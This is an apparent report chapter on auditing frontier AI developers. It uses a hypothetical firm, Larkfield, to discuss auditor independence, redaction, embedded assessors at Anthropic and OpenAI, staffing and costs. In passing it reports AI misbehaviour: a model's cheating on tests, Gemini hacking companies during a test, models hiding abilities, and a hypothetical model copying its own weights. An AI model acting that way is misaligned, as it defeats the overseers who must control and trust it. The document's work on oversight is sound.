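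Larkfield's safety team writes the 200 questions, runs them and builds the filters. The internal auditors would check that work and should have had no part in it. They would also answer to different people from the safety team, which could matter when managers reorganise. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says that the team remains. If a reorganisation at Larkfield left nobody in charge of biological risks, a chief audit executive could tell the board directly.

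Internal auditors still work for the company, and the public would not normally see their reports, so they can't replace an outside auditor. But they can save the outside auditor time. Larkfield's outside auditor could repeat a sample of the internal auditors' tests and, if the results matched, rely on more of their work.

Gomez and colleagues propose a design for such a department but have not tested it at an AI developer. In December 2025, they found little evidence that any checks at frontier developers covered company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Developers now have more reasons to create such a department. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and reporting to the board, and the internal team that the White House accord calls for could fill that role.

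### From finding to repair

Larkfield should see a draft of the outside auditor's report, because auditors make mistakes. It might get ten working days to point out factual errors, such as a wrong test date, and provide evidence. It should not be able to change a finding from "serious" to "moderate". The auditor would decide on each correction, and Larkfield could publish a reply if it still disagreed.

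Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are close to this. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they want, including any concerns about how Anthropic treated them. But the policy requires a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trust is a body of outsiders that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

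A company may also fix problems while the auditor is still writing, as Anthropic did during METR's review of its sabotage report. Fast repairs are good for safety, but the audit report should still list what the auditor first found. Otherwise a company that neglected its controls all year and repaired them in the last week would look as careful as one that had maintained them all along.

Every finding then needs a named owner, a deadline and a second test. Larkfield might have to repair a failing filter before its next release but have three months to add a missing field to its logs. A finding should stay open until it passes the second test, even if the owner says the work is done. Bu reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Similarly, a serious overdue repair could block Larkfield's next release unless the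 board made a written exception.

The board should see serious findings while it can still act on them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve a Risk Report, and then the board and the trust receive it with the internal feedback. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board considers a report, which would be an improvement.

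OpenAI's guidelines put more checks before the decision. For each safety argument, a colleague writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. The guidelines also call for giving auditors enough access to verify the argument. They don't show how often a dissent report has changed a training run or a leader has used the veto. An auditor could ask for a year's dissent reports and count these cases.

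Some changes should reopen a finding before the next yearly audit. Under the guidelines, OpenAI must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety argument. Larkfield could agree in advance with its auditor which events would reopen a finding, including a new model, a looser filter, a serious incident or a reorganisation of the safety team. After a serious incident, Gomez and colleagues suggest repeating the audit every three or six months to see whether the repairs last. The auditor would need to re-examine only what the change affected. If Larkfield connected Lark to a new search tool, the auditor would retest the filters but would not have to interview the board.

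## How can auditors see enough without exposing secrets?

An auditor who sees only what is safe to publish can add little to what the public already knows, but a developer that opens its records could lose its trade secrets or even the model itself. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded by letting outside assessors work in their offices, on quite different terms.

### Six reasons for secrecy

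"Confidential" can mean several things at Larkfield, and a protection that works for one kind of secret may be useless for another.

Trade secrets, such as the data mixture Larkfield used to train Lark, are valuable because competitors could copy them. A contract protects them fairly well, since Larkfield could sue an auditor that passed them on. Many also lose their value within a year or two, so the auditor might later publish what it first had to leave out.

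A contract does much less to protect Lark's weights. If thieves copied them from an auditor's server, Larkfield could sue the auditor but could not get the weights back. It is safer for the auditor to study the weights on Larkfield's computers, using software that allows experiments but not downloads.

Audits can also produce dangerous information. Suppose a biologist finds a series of requests that gets Lark to correct a failed step in growing a pathogen. The report should say that the filter failed and how badly. Larkfield could let the auditor publish the requests once it had fixed the filter, but Lark's answers would still be dangerous in ten years.

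Customers' secrets are different because Larkfield has no right to give them away. To learn how Lark behaves in ordinary use, auditors could study a random sample of conversations with the names removed. They could also run searches that return only numbers, such as how often Lark answered a request after the biology filter had flagged it.

If a government restricts information for national security, Larkfield can't decide alone who sees it. The auditor might need to use staff with security clearances and add a classified annex to its report. METR (2026) already puts models with government restrictions on access in one of its more sensitive classes of data.

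The auditor must keep its test questions secret from Larkfield. If it can't use an enclave, it can send the questions on the day of the test, assume that Larkfield has logged them and write new ones for next year.

An auditor who is refused a document should therefore ask which of these reasons applies. Larkfield would have trouble naming any of them if it cited "security" to withhold the list of people who attended a release meeting.

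### What an auditor loses with less access

| Access | What Larkfield's auditor could use | What the auditor loses compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Lark's weights, training records, internal models, logs and staff | |
| Partial | Lark without filters, its written reasoning, some documents and interviews | Choosing the samples, retraining the model, looking for models nobody mentioned |
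| Interface only | The service that customers use | Lark's reasoning, its behaviour without filters, any company record |

With full access, the auditor could train Lark briefly on a few biology problems and repeat the 200 questions. If the score jumped from 54 to 80 per cent, the first score had probably understated Lark's ability. The auditor could also trace bad behaviour back to the stage of training where it began. The auditor could do all of this without a copy of the weights leaving the building.

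With partial access, the auditor depends on what Larkfield chooses to hand over. METR had roughly this level of access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let METR use the finished model and a version without the usual safeguards through an interface, where it could also see the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about the company. This was enough to reveal a lot of cheating, but tests of a finished model reveal little about how it learned to cheat.

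Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also come too late for models that a company already uses internally. Apollo does this kind of testing for a living and would benefit from wider access, but the attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, which supports Apollo's argument.

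An auditor who has only the customer interface may not be able to tell why a model refused a request. If Lark declines to explain a laboratory step, a filter may have blocked the request, Lark's training may have taught it to refuse, or Lark may lack the information needed to answer. If someone stole Lark and removed its safeguards, it would be harmless only in the last case.

Access is of limited use to auditors who can't interpret what they see. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

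### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

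The six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, although those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them.

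METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. Сизов lists customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say in public whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

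In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme that appears much more restrictive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. Each of the four assessors has an agreed subject.

| Assessor and host | Subject | A notable limit |
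|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models and records |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
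| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the assessor Transluce, gives the clearest account of the terms of access. It describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's, and calls the pilot a first step towards a more complete assessment in early 2027.

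Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. In September, it argued that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has. But in November it accepted what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access", so the pilot falls short of Apollo's own standard.

Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

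Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it finished in October, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has plausibly kept its promise under the White House accord but has not kept Altman's. He still welcomes the work because nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. That seems fair. A narrow assessment can also be detailed. METR will be able to sample checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from OpenAI's largest run, whereas a year earlier outsiders rarely saw anything from inside a training run.

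### Clean rooms, notes and split teams

Auditors who work in a developer's offices, on its computers, do not need to take its secrets off-site. For its most sensitive material, Larkfield could set up a clean room like those that intelligence agencies use for classified documents. Auditors would leave their phones and bags outside. The room would block sound and radio signals, guards would search it regularly for hidden devices, and the computers would have no internet connection. The auditors could run experiments on Lark's weights there for a month without being able to send out a copy.

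Illinois will let developers forbid auditors to take notes, but someone who reads 300 pages in a closed room and writes about them from memory will make mistakes, and a second auditor could not check the work. Larkfield could instead let the auditors keep notes in a locked cabinet inside the room. Its managers should not read them, because the notes would show which employees had been frank and what the auditors planned to check next. If the auditors wanted to take a figure out of the room for their report, Larkfield could review that figure alone.

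An audit firm can also limit how many of its own people know a secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR already divides its staff in a similar way. It uses six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal codename (METR, 2026). Only the researchers testing that model can see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to a model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access.

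If two specialists may read Larkfield's training records but the lead auditor may not, she has to vouch for evidence she has never seen when she signs the report. It would be better to include her in the group with access and leave out someone who doesn't need the records.

Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. For example, a model could go through Larkfield's internal messages and count the times staff bypassed a safety rule. But GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes when METR used it to read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, so the auditors would have to check some of the original messages themselves. They should also avoid using Lark to summarise evidence about Lark.

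Sensitive evidence can go into a confidential annex for people who are entitled to read it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For its spring report on four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control over that version. A board can act on an annex quickly, but it may have approved the decision that the auditors criticise. In that case, a regulator should have the annex too. The Illinois act does not clearly guarantee this.

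### Who decides what to remove?

Suppose Larkfield's auditor writes: "For 11 days in May, staff turned off the biology filter on an internal model to speed up work on Lark 2, which is training on 40,000 chips." Larkfield has a good reason to remove the name of its next product and the number of chips. If it also removed the references to the filter and the 11 days, readers would lose the finding. The auditor could publish: "For 11 days, staff turned off a safety filter on an internal model to save time."

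A sensible rule would require Larkfield to name the kind of secret behind each removal and explain why removing less would not protect it. Anthropic's predefined categories for METR come fairly close to this. Transluce's terms are looser, because OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything Transluce learns on site.

According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That is a good principle, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce. Most embarrassing facts about a company are also confidential, so the company can usually cite confidentiality as its reason for removing them.

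Apollo has also agreed to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's faulty memory. But under the same rule, if an engineer told Larkfield's auditor that the board saw Lark's score only 20 minutes before release, Larkfield could keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless the auditor found evidence such as a timestamped email. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

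OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. An auditor that finds a way around a filter should give the company time to fix the flaw. In software security, researchers often allow 90 days. Larkfield's contract should set a similar limit, because an open-ended delay would let the company block publication.

Transluce first raises a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it can also approach the committee directly. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. At Anthropic, METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, which puts pressure on the company but does not restore the text.

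Larkfield and its auditor could agree before the audit on a neutral expert who would read both versions and rule within ten days. They would also need a default in case the expert was late. A disputed trade secret could then go into the report, since the harm would mostly be commercial. Disputed details about making a pathogen should stay out, because nobody could undo the mistake of publishing them.

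### Do auditors make theft easier?

Giving outside auditors access gives thieves more people to trick or bribe and more computers to attack. Hackers have already tried such attacks. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year.

In March, a METR researcher put an app on the public internet from a personal cloud computer, and a fault in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker stole a key to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing power and the developer had provided the credits for free. The researcher had no access to developers' secrets.

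In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database that was supposed to hold only harmless data but also contained some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the same system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything private. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

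So the complaint is justified, at least for material that auditors keep on their own systems. It is weaker when they work on the developer's computers. Six METR staff add at most 3 per cent to the 200 or more employees who already receive Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports. But METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy who recruited the right person there might learn the secrets of two competitors. This is a good reason for METR to keep its teams separate.

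Outside tests can also let a model escape its test environment. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, links to a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, which had also been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic has since resumed outside cybersecurity tests and now imposes security requirements on the evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Keeping all tests in-house would not remove the danger, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Both kinds of incident are reasons to set minimum security standards for auditors, and dangerous cyber tests probably need stricter standards than interviews or document reviews.

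### Can a company bury a bad finding?

The best test so far is METR's November report on Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible for a report on the pace of its research, and speeding up other developers could also increase the danger. But readers cannot check whether each cut was necessary. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, though METR had begun this assessment in August, before the announcement.

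Anthropic did not suppress the verdict, though. METR's companion review was covered by the same redaction terms, and in it METR still disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold.

OpenAI can keep findings from the public more directly, because Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If an auditor under the same terms found Larkfield's research model trying to copy its own weights to another server, the auditor could tell the board but could not warn anyone else. Larkfield's customers would read a report about Lark and might reasonably assume it covered everything the auditor had found.

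Some earlier terms were stricter. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. They let METR report the model's cheating, so a right of approval does not always lead to censorship. But it gives the company's publicists a say over the auditor's wording, and readers can't see earlier drafts. Auditors may also have no other outlet, since METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information.

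*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that even an honest company and an honest auditor are not enough, because the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't examine. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR's experience supports Cotra's argument. It reported that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read the data differently if they had seen it. A second audit team with the same access could provide some of the missing scrutiny, and the developer could release the evidence once it was no longer commercially sensitive.

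Auditors can also report what they were not allowed to see. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When little is missing, one sentence is enough, as in METR's spring report, where METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

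The refusal should also change the auditor's conclusion. When a company withholds important records from a financial auditor, the auditor may qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Larkfield's auditor might write: "On March 4 we asked for a list of all internal models. Larkfield declined, citing trade secrets. We cannot say whether it has a model more dangerous than Lark." Larkfield would keep its secret but could no longer present a good result for Lark as a good result for the company.

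The contract has to protect those sentences, or Larkfield could redact them too. Even then, some gaps are hard to report. METR found that it could not clearly describe some of the missing evidence at Anthropic without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. An auditor also can't report a refusal unless it knew enough to make the request, so a developer with a secret model would do best if nobody thought to ask for the list.

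## Who would do the audits, what would they cost and who should pay?

An auditor needs experience of how frontier developers work to know to ask Larkfield for that list, and the developers compete to hire people with that experience. Legally required audits will therefore depend on a small group of specialists, unless people from older professions can learn the work quickly.

### The possible auditors

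Five kinds of organisation could take part in a frontier audit, though none has all the skills needed to examine a whole company.

| Possible auditor | What it could do at Larkfield | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio | Test Lark for dangerous abilities and judge whether the 200 questions are too easy | Staff, and long experience of company-wide controls |
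| Government institutes, such as the UK's AISI | Test Lark using classified knowledge of weapons and hacking | Distance from politics, and salaries that match the industry's |
| Accounting firms | Check whether staff followed the rules and the board saw the score | Skill in testing models |
| Cybersecurity assessors | Try to steal Lark's weights | Knowledge of biology and of how models behave |
| Testing laboratories | Repeat a written test exactly | Agreed tests for frontier models |

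Accounting firms may get much of the early work. Scott Wisor, policy director of a nonprofit that backed the Illinois law, said in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that people broadly expect developers to be able to use the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). These firms have large staffs and long experience checking records that clients are reluctant to share.

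Accounting firms' work on the EU's platform audits suggests that they could check an AI developer's procedures but would need specialists to judge the quality of its tests. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, writes that the Big Four could handle the procedural duties, such as checking whether a platform had documented its risk management, but that the field was not ready to judge how the platforms' algorithms behaved, and each audit firm had to invent its own test of what counted as enough. Brown runs BABL AI, a specialist firm that competes for this work, but the published platform audits support this account. At Larkfield, an accounting firm could establish that the staff had asked all 200 questions, but it would need a biologist to judge whether the questions were any good.

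Cybersecurity assessors are further along, because for decades companies have paid outsiders to attack their networks. Brundage and colleagues report that some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors, but that methods for problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights, are much less developed. They also point out that a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. If a hired team spent three weeks trying to reach Lark's weights and failed, a foreign intelligence service with a year might still succeed.

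Government institutes can work with secrets that no private firm may see. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in yearly funding when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, making it much larger than any of the nonprofits. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far less. But a government may be the developer's customer or want its own country's companies to win, and a new minister can quickly change an institute's priorities.

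The obvious answer is to combine these groups. AVERI co-founder Miles Brundage imagines "dream teams" with members from an audit firm, a security-testing firm, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). One organisation would lead the audit, hire the others as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole report.

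At Larkfield, an accounting firm might lead the audit, with SecureBio reviewing the biology test and a security firm attacking the research server. The lead firm could then sign conclusions it does not understand. If SecureBio reported that the 200 questions were worthless, the accountants would have to know that this mattered more than six missing signatures on a form. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

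### Are there enough of them?

Irwin (November 2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people had the skills to staff a strong system of oversight. Irwin's example was a Massachusetts proposal that would give outside assessors early access to models and the power to question developers. Training more people may take longer than many supporters of such laws realise.

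METR had between 21 and 50 staff in January, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each have six people. By a rough calculation, putting a team of that size at each company that signed the White House accord would take 36 people. At least twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and a team at each would take at least 72 people, more than METR and Apollo employed between them, including managers.

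Those teams would cover only some of the risks. Staff at METR and Apollo mostly study whether models might escape control or deceive their developers, so each company's audit would also need biologists, security testers and people who can review board minutes. If a second team repeated a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, the total would rise again.

This head count probably overstates how hard the Illinois audit is. Much of that audit is comparing records with rules, and the accounting firms have plenty of people who can do that. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could cover most developers at the lower assurance levels by drawing on other professions, but couldn't immediately meet demand for the highest levels. The shortage is worst for adequacy assessments, which require judging whether a test or safeguard is good enough.

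Auditors struggle to hire because the same people could earn more at a developer. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that METR competes directly with frontier companies for staff and that its fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree. Three of METR's technical staff earned between about $216,000 and $244,000, according to its 2024 tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. These are good salaries for a charity, but Barnes describes pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing".

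Universities are the most promising source of new auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. Hiring them would create conflicts of interest, since a doctoral student who audits Larkfield may later want a job there.

Fear of lawsuits could also reduce the supply of audits. If an auditor published a harsh but honest report and Larkfield's share price fell, Larkfield might sue for far more than the auditor was worth. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which most need it. They favour a narrow legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, designed never to free both the auditor and the developer from liability for the same harm.

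Lawmakers can delay an audit requirement until there are enough auditors, and one federal bill attempts this. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor within a year of the government licensing the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". But the year would begin for all of these developers even if that assessor could take only one client. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether there were enough licensed assessors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to House committees in July, and it has not become law.

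### What accreditation proves

While Illinois was debating its audit requirement, the state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to clarify who could do the work, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The final Act requires "demonstrated competence" but does not specify how an auditor should demonstrate it.

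Other industries use accreditation, in which an authoritative body formally recognises that an auditor is competent and independent. Many countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, while the United States has several, including ANAB. These bodies examine the certifiers, not the companies, like Larkfield, that seek certification. They read the certifiers' procedures, check their staff's qualifications and watch them carry out real audits, and they return regularly to see whether standards have slipped.

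Certifiers of management systems must meet a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Together, the two standards require certifiers to use people who understand auditing, AI and its risks, to allow enough time for the client's size and complexity, and to stay impartial. A certifier could not, for example, help Larkfield design its risk procedures and then certify them a few months later.

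These rules are sensible, and the Illinois Act has no equivalent for several of them. But they cover audits of management systems. An accredited certifier could know enough to ask for Larkfield's procedure on biological risk and not know how to find an ability that Lark was hiding. Nobody would have tested the certifier on that, because certifying a management system does not require it.

Accreditation can cover technical skill. Under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are accredited for particular tests, and they often demonstrate their competence by measuring the same sample as other laboratories and comparing results. A similar approach might work for auditors of frontier models. An accreditation body could train a model to hide a known ability, give each candidate two weeks with it, and see who finds the ability. The results would be better evidence of skill than the candidates'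 degrees. But the body would need a steady supply of new models, because future candidates would soon learn the answers to past tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. Everyone in it would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, information security or alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's). An organisation could be accredited if it had enough qualified staff and a good system for checking its own work. People without accreditation could still help with limited tasks, such as running technical analyses, so that newcomers could learn on the job.

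Under this system, Larkfield's customers could see that its lead auditor had the basic qualification but that nobody on the team had the biosecurity endorsement. The hard part would be setting the first examinations, because the few hundred people best able to write them are also the people who would take them.

Individual qualifications already exist. Brown lists certificates from two professional associations, ISACA and the IAPP, and from BABL AI itself. These may show that someone has studied AI governance or auditing, which is useful background for an audit of Larkfield but far from enough to conduct one.

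Brown also argues that people in AI are wasting effort by redesigning the audit profession when a good design exists. ISAE 3000 is an international standard for checking claims about things other than past financial results. It covers the auditor's independence, the evidence an opinion needs, and two levels of assurance. For "reasonable" assurance the auditor gives a positive opinion, while for "limited" assurance the auditor reports only whether anything seemed wrong. The European Commission drew on ISAE 3000 for the platform audits. An Illinois auditor who needs "generally accepted auditing standards" in 2028 could plausibly start with it or its American equivalent.

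ISAE 3000 would set out how Larkfield's auditor should work, but not what counts as safe. An auditor following it must have criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Lark is safe" fails that test, but "Lark's filters blocked at least 99 per cent of these 5,000 requests" could pass if experts agreed that the requests were the right ones. Brown accepts that such criteria are mostly missing. TechNet, an industry group, made a related complaint about the Illinois bill, saying it would force private auditors into "highly subjective determinations". That objection is fair when auditors have to assess adequacy without agreed criteria, but weaker against the compliance audit that Illinois adopted.

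### What an audit would cost

Nobody knows what a frontier audit would cost on the open market, because hardly any are sold. METR did the most detailed assessments so far and did not charge for them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

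The cost of employing specialists gives a way to check these figures. Kahn reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, and had raised $7.5 million by January. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At the same rate:

- METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which took about 2.5 people eleven weeks, would cost about $250,000;
- six people for four months, like Apollo's team at OpenAI, would cost about $930,000;
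- six people for a year would cost about $2.8 million.

AVERI is a research institute, so its costs may differ from an audit firm's, but the results are close to Brundage and colleagues' estimates for work of similar length. They leave out computing, which can be expensive. To analyse the Hugging Face attack, METR used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, enough to pay for an AAL-1 audit.

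Whether $1 million is a lot depends on the developer. Illinois will require audits only of companies with revenue above $500 million a year, for which $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The FRONTIER Act would cover companies with much less revenue. It would require yearly compliance audits of "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also need continuing adequacy assessments.

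| Smallest company covered | Revenue a year | AI spending a year | Assumed cost of audits | Share of revenue | Share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | $500 million | No threshold | $1 million | 0.2% | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | About $17 million | About $333 million | $1 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | About $1.7 billion | About $3.3 billion | $5 million | 0.3% | 0.15% |

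If a developer earns $17 million and spends $333 million, investors are funding most of its spending, so the price of an audit is better compared with spending than with revenue. A $1 million audit would take 6 per cent of revenue, which would be a heavy burden for a business that relies on its sales, but it would add only 0.3 per cent to this developer's spending. A compliance audit might also cost well under $1 million. At $300,000, it would equal 1.8 per cent of revenue and 0.09 per cent of spending.

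These thresholds leave out most start-ups, but start-ups could still have to pay for audits if big customers began to demand them from every supplier. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market, and argues for matching the amount of audit work to the risk. A company that builds a scheduling assistant on Lark could rely on Larkfield's audit and pay only for a check of its own product. It should not have to pay for a test of whether Lark can help make a pathogen.

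Larkfield would also have costs beyond the auditor's bill. If 30 employees each spent two weeks finding records, answering questions and correcting the draft, the company would lose more than a year of one skilled person's work, probably worth several hundred thousand dollars. The auditors might also need many of the chips that Larkfield's researchers want.

Delaying a release could cost more than everything else. Suppose Larkfield earns $500 million a year and expects its next model to raise that by a fifth. Each week of delay would then cost it about $1.9 million in revenue, nearly twice the price of the audit. An annual audit of past conduct need not delay any release, but a test that must finish before release could. Larkfield would therefore have good reason to give the auditors early versions of the model and to hire them well before it needed them.

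Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable tools to lower some costs. But they think auditors may need to spend more on computing as the dangers grow, which could cancel the savings.

### Who should pay?

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay its own auditor. Illinois will allow this and the FRONTIER Act would too, though both prohibit fees that depend on the result. Larkfield, rather than taxpayers, would pay to check a risk that it created.

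An auditor who earns $1 million from Larkfield in 2028 and hopes to earn another million in 2029 has a reason to be lenient, even if the 2028 fee is safe. Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular alternative, but they called for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. The law Illinois has since passed keeps the old arrangement, and the federal bill would too.

Developers could instead pay into a common pool, and an outside body would use it to assign and pay the auditors. This option has the best evidence behind it, because central payment was part of a set of changes that made factory auditors in Gujarat more honest. If twelve developers each paid in $1.2 million, the pool could cover a $1 million audit of each developer and a second team to repeat a fifth of the work.

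Equal payments would be unfair to smaller developers, though, and a levy on AI spending could fix that. A rate of 0.1 per cent would raise about $333,000 from the smallest "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, enough for an AAL-1 audit by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. It would raise about $3.3 million from the smallest "very large" developer, which might pay for continuous auditing. Companies would argue about what counts as AI spending, and Larkfield might relabel some of its training costs as customer service. But the bill already needs a definition of AI spending to decide which companies it applies to, and it would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

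If the developers' own trade body controlled the pooled money, developers could collectively choose lenient auditors, which would be little better than each developer choosing its own.

Insurers look like natural customers for audits, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might require audits before they cover AI companies, or businesses that depend on AI. Some of this has begun. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a specialist AI insurer. It combines a standard accountants' report on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

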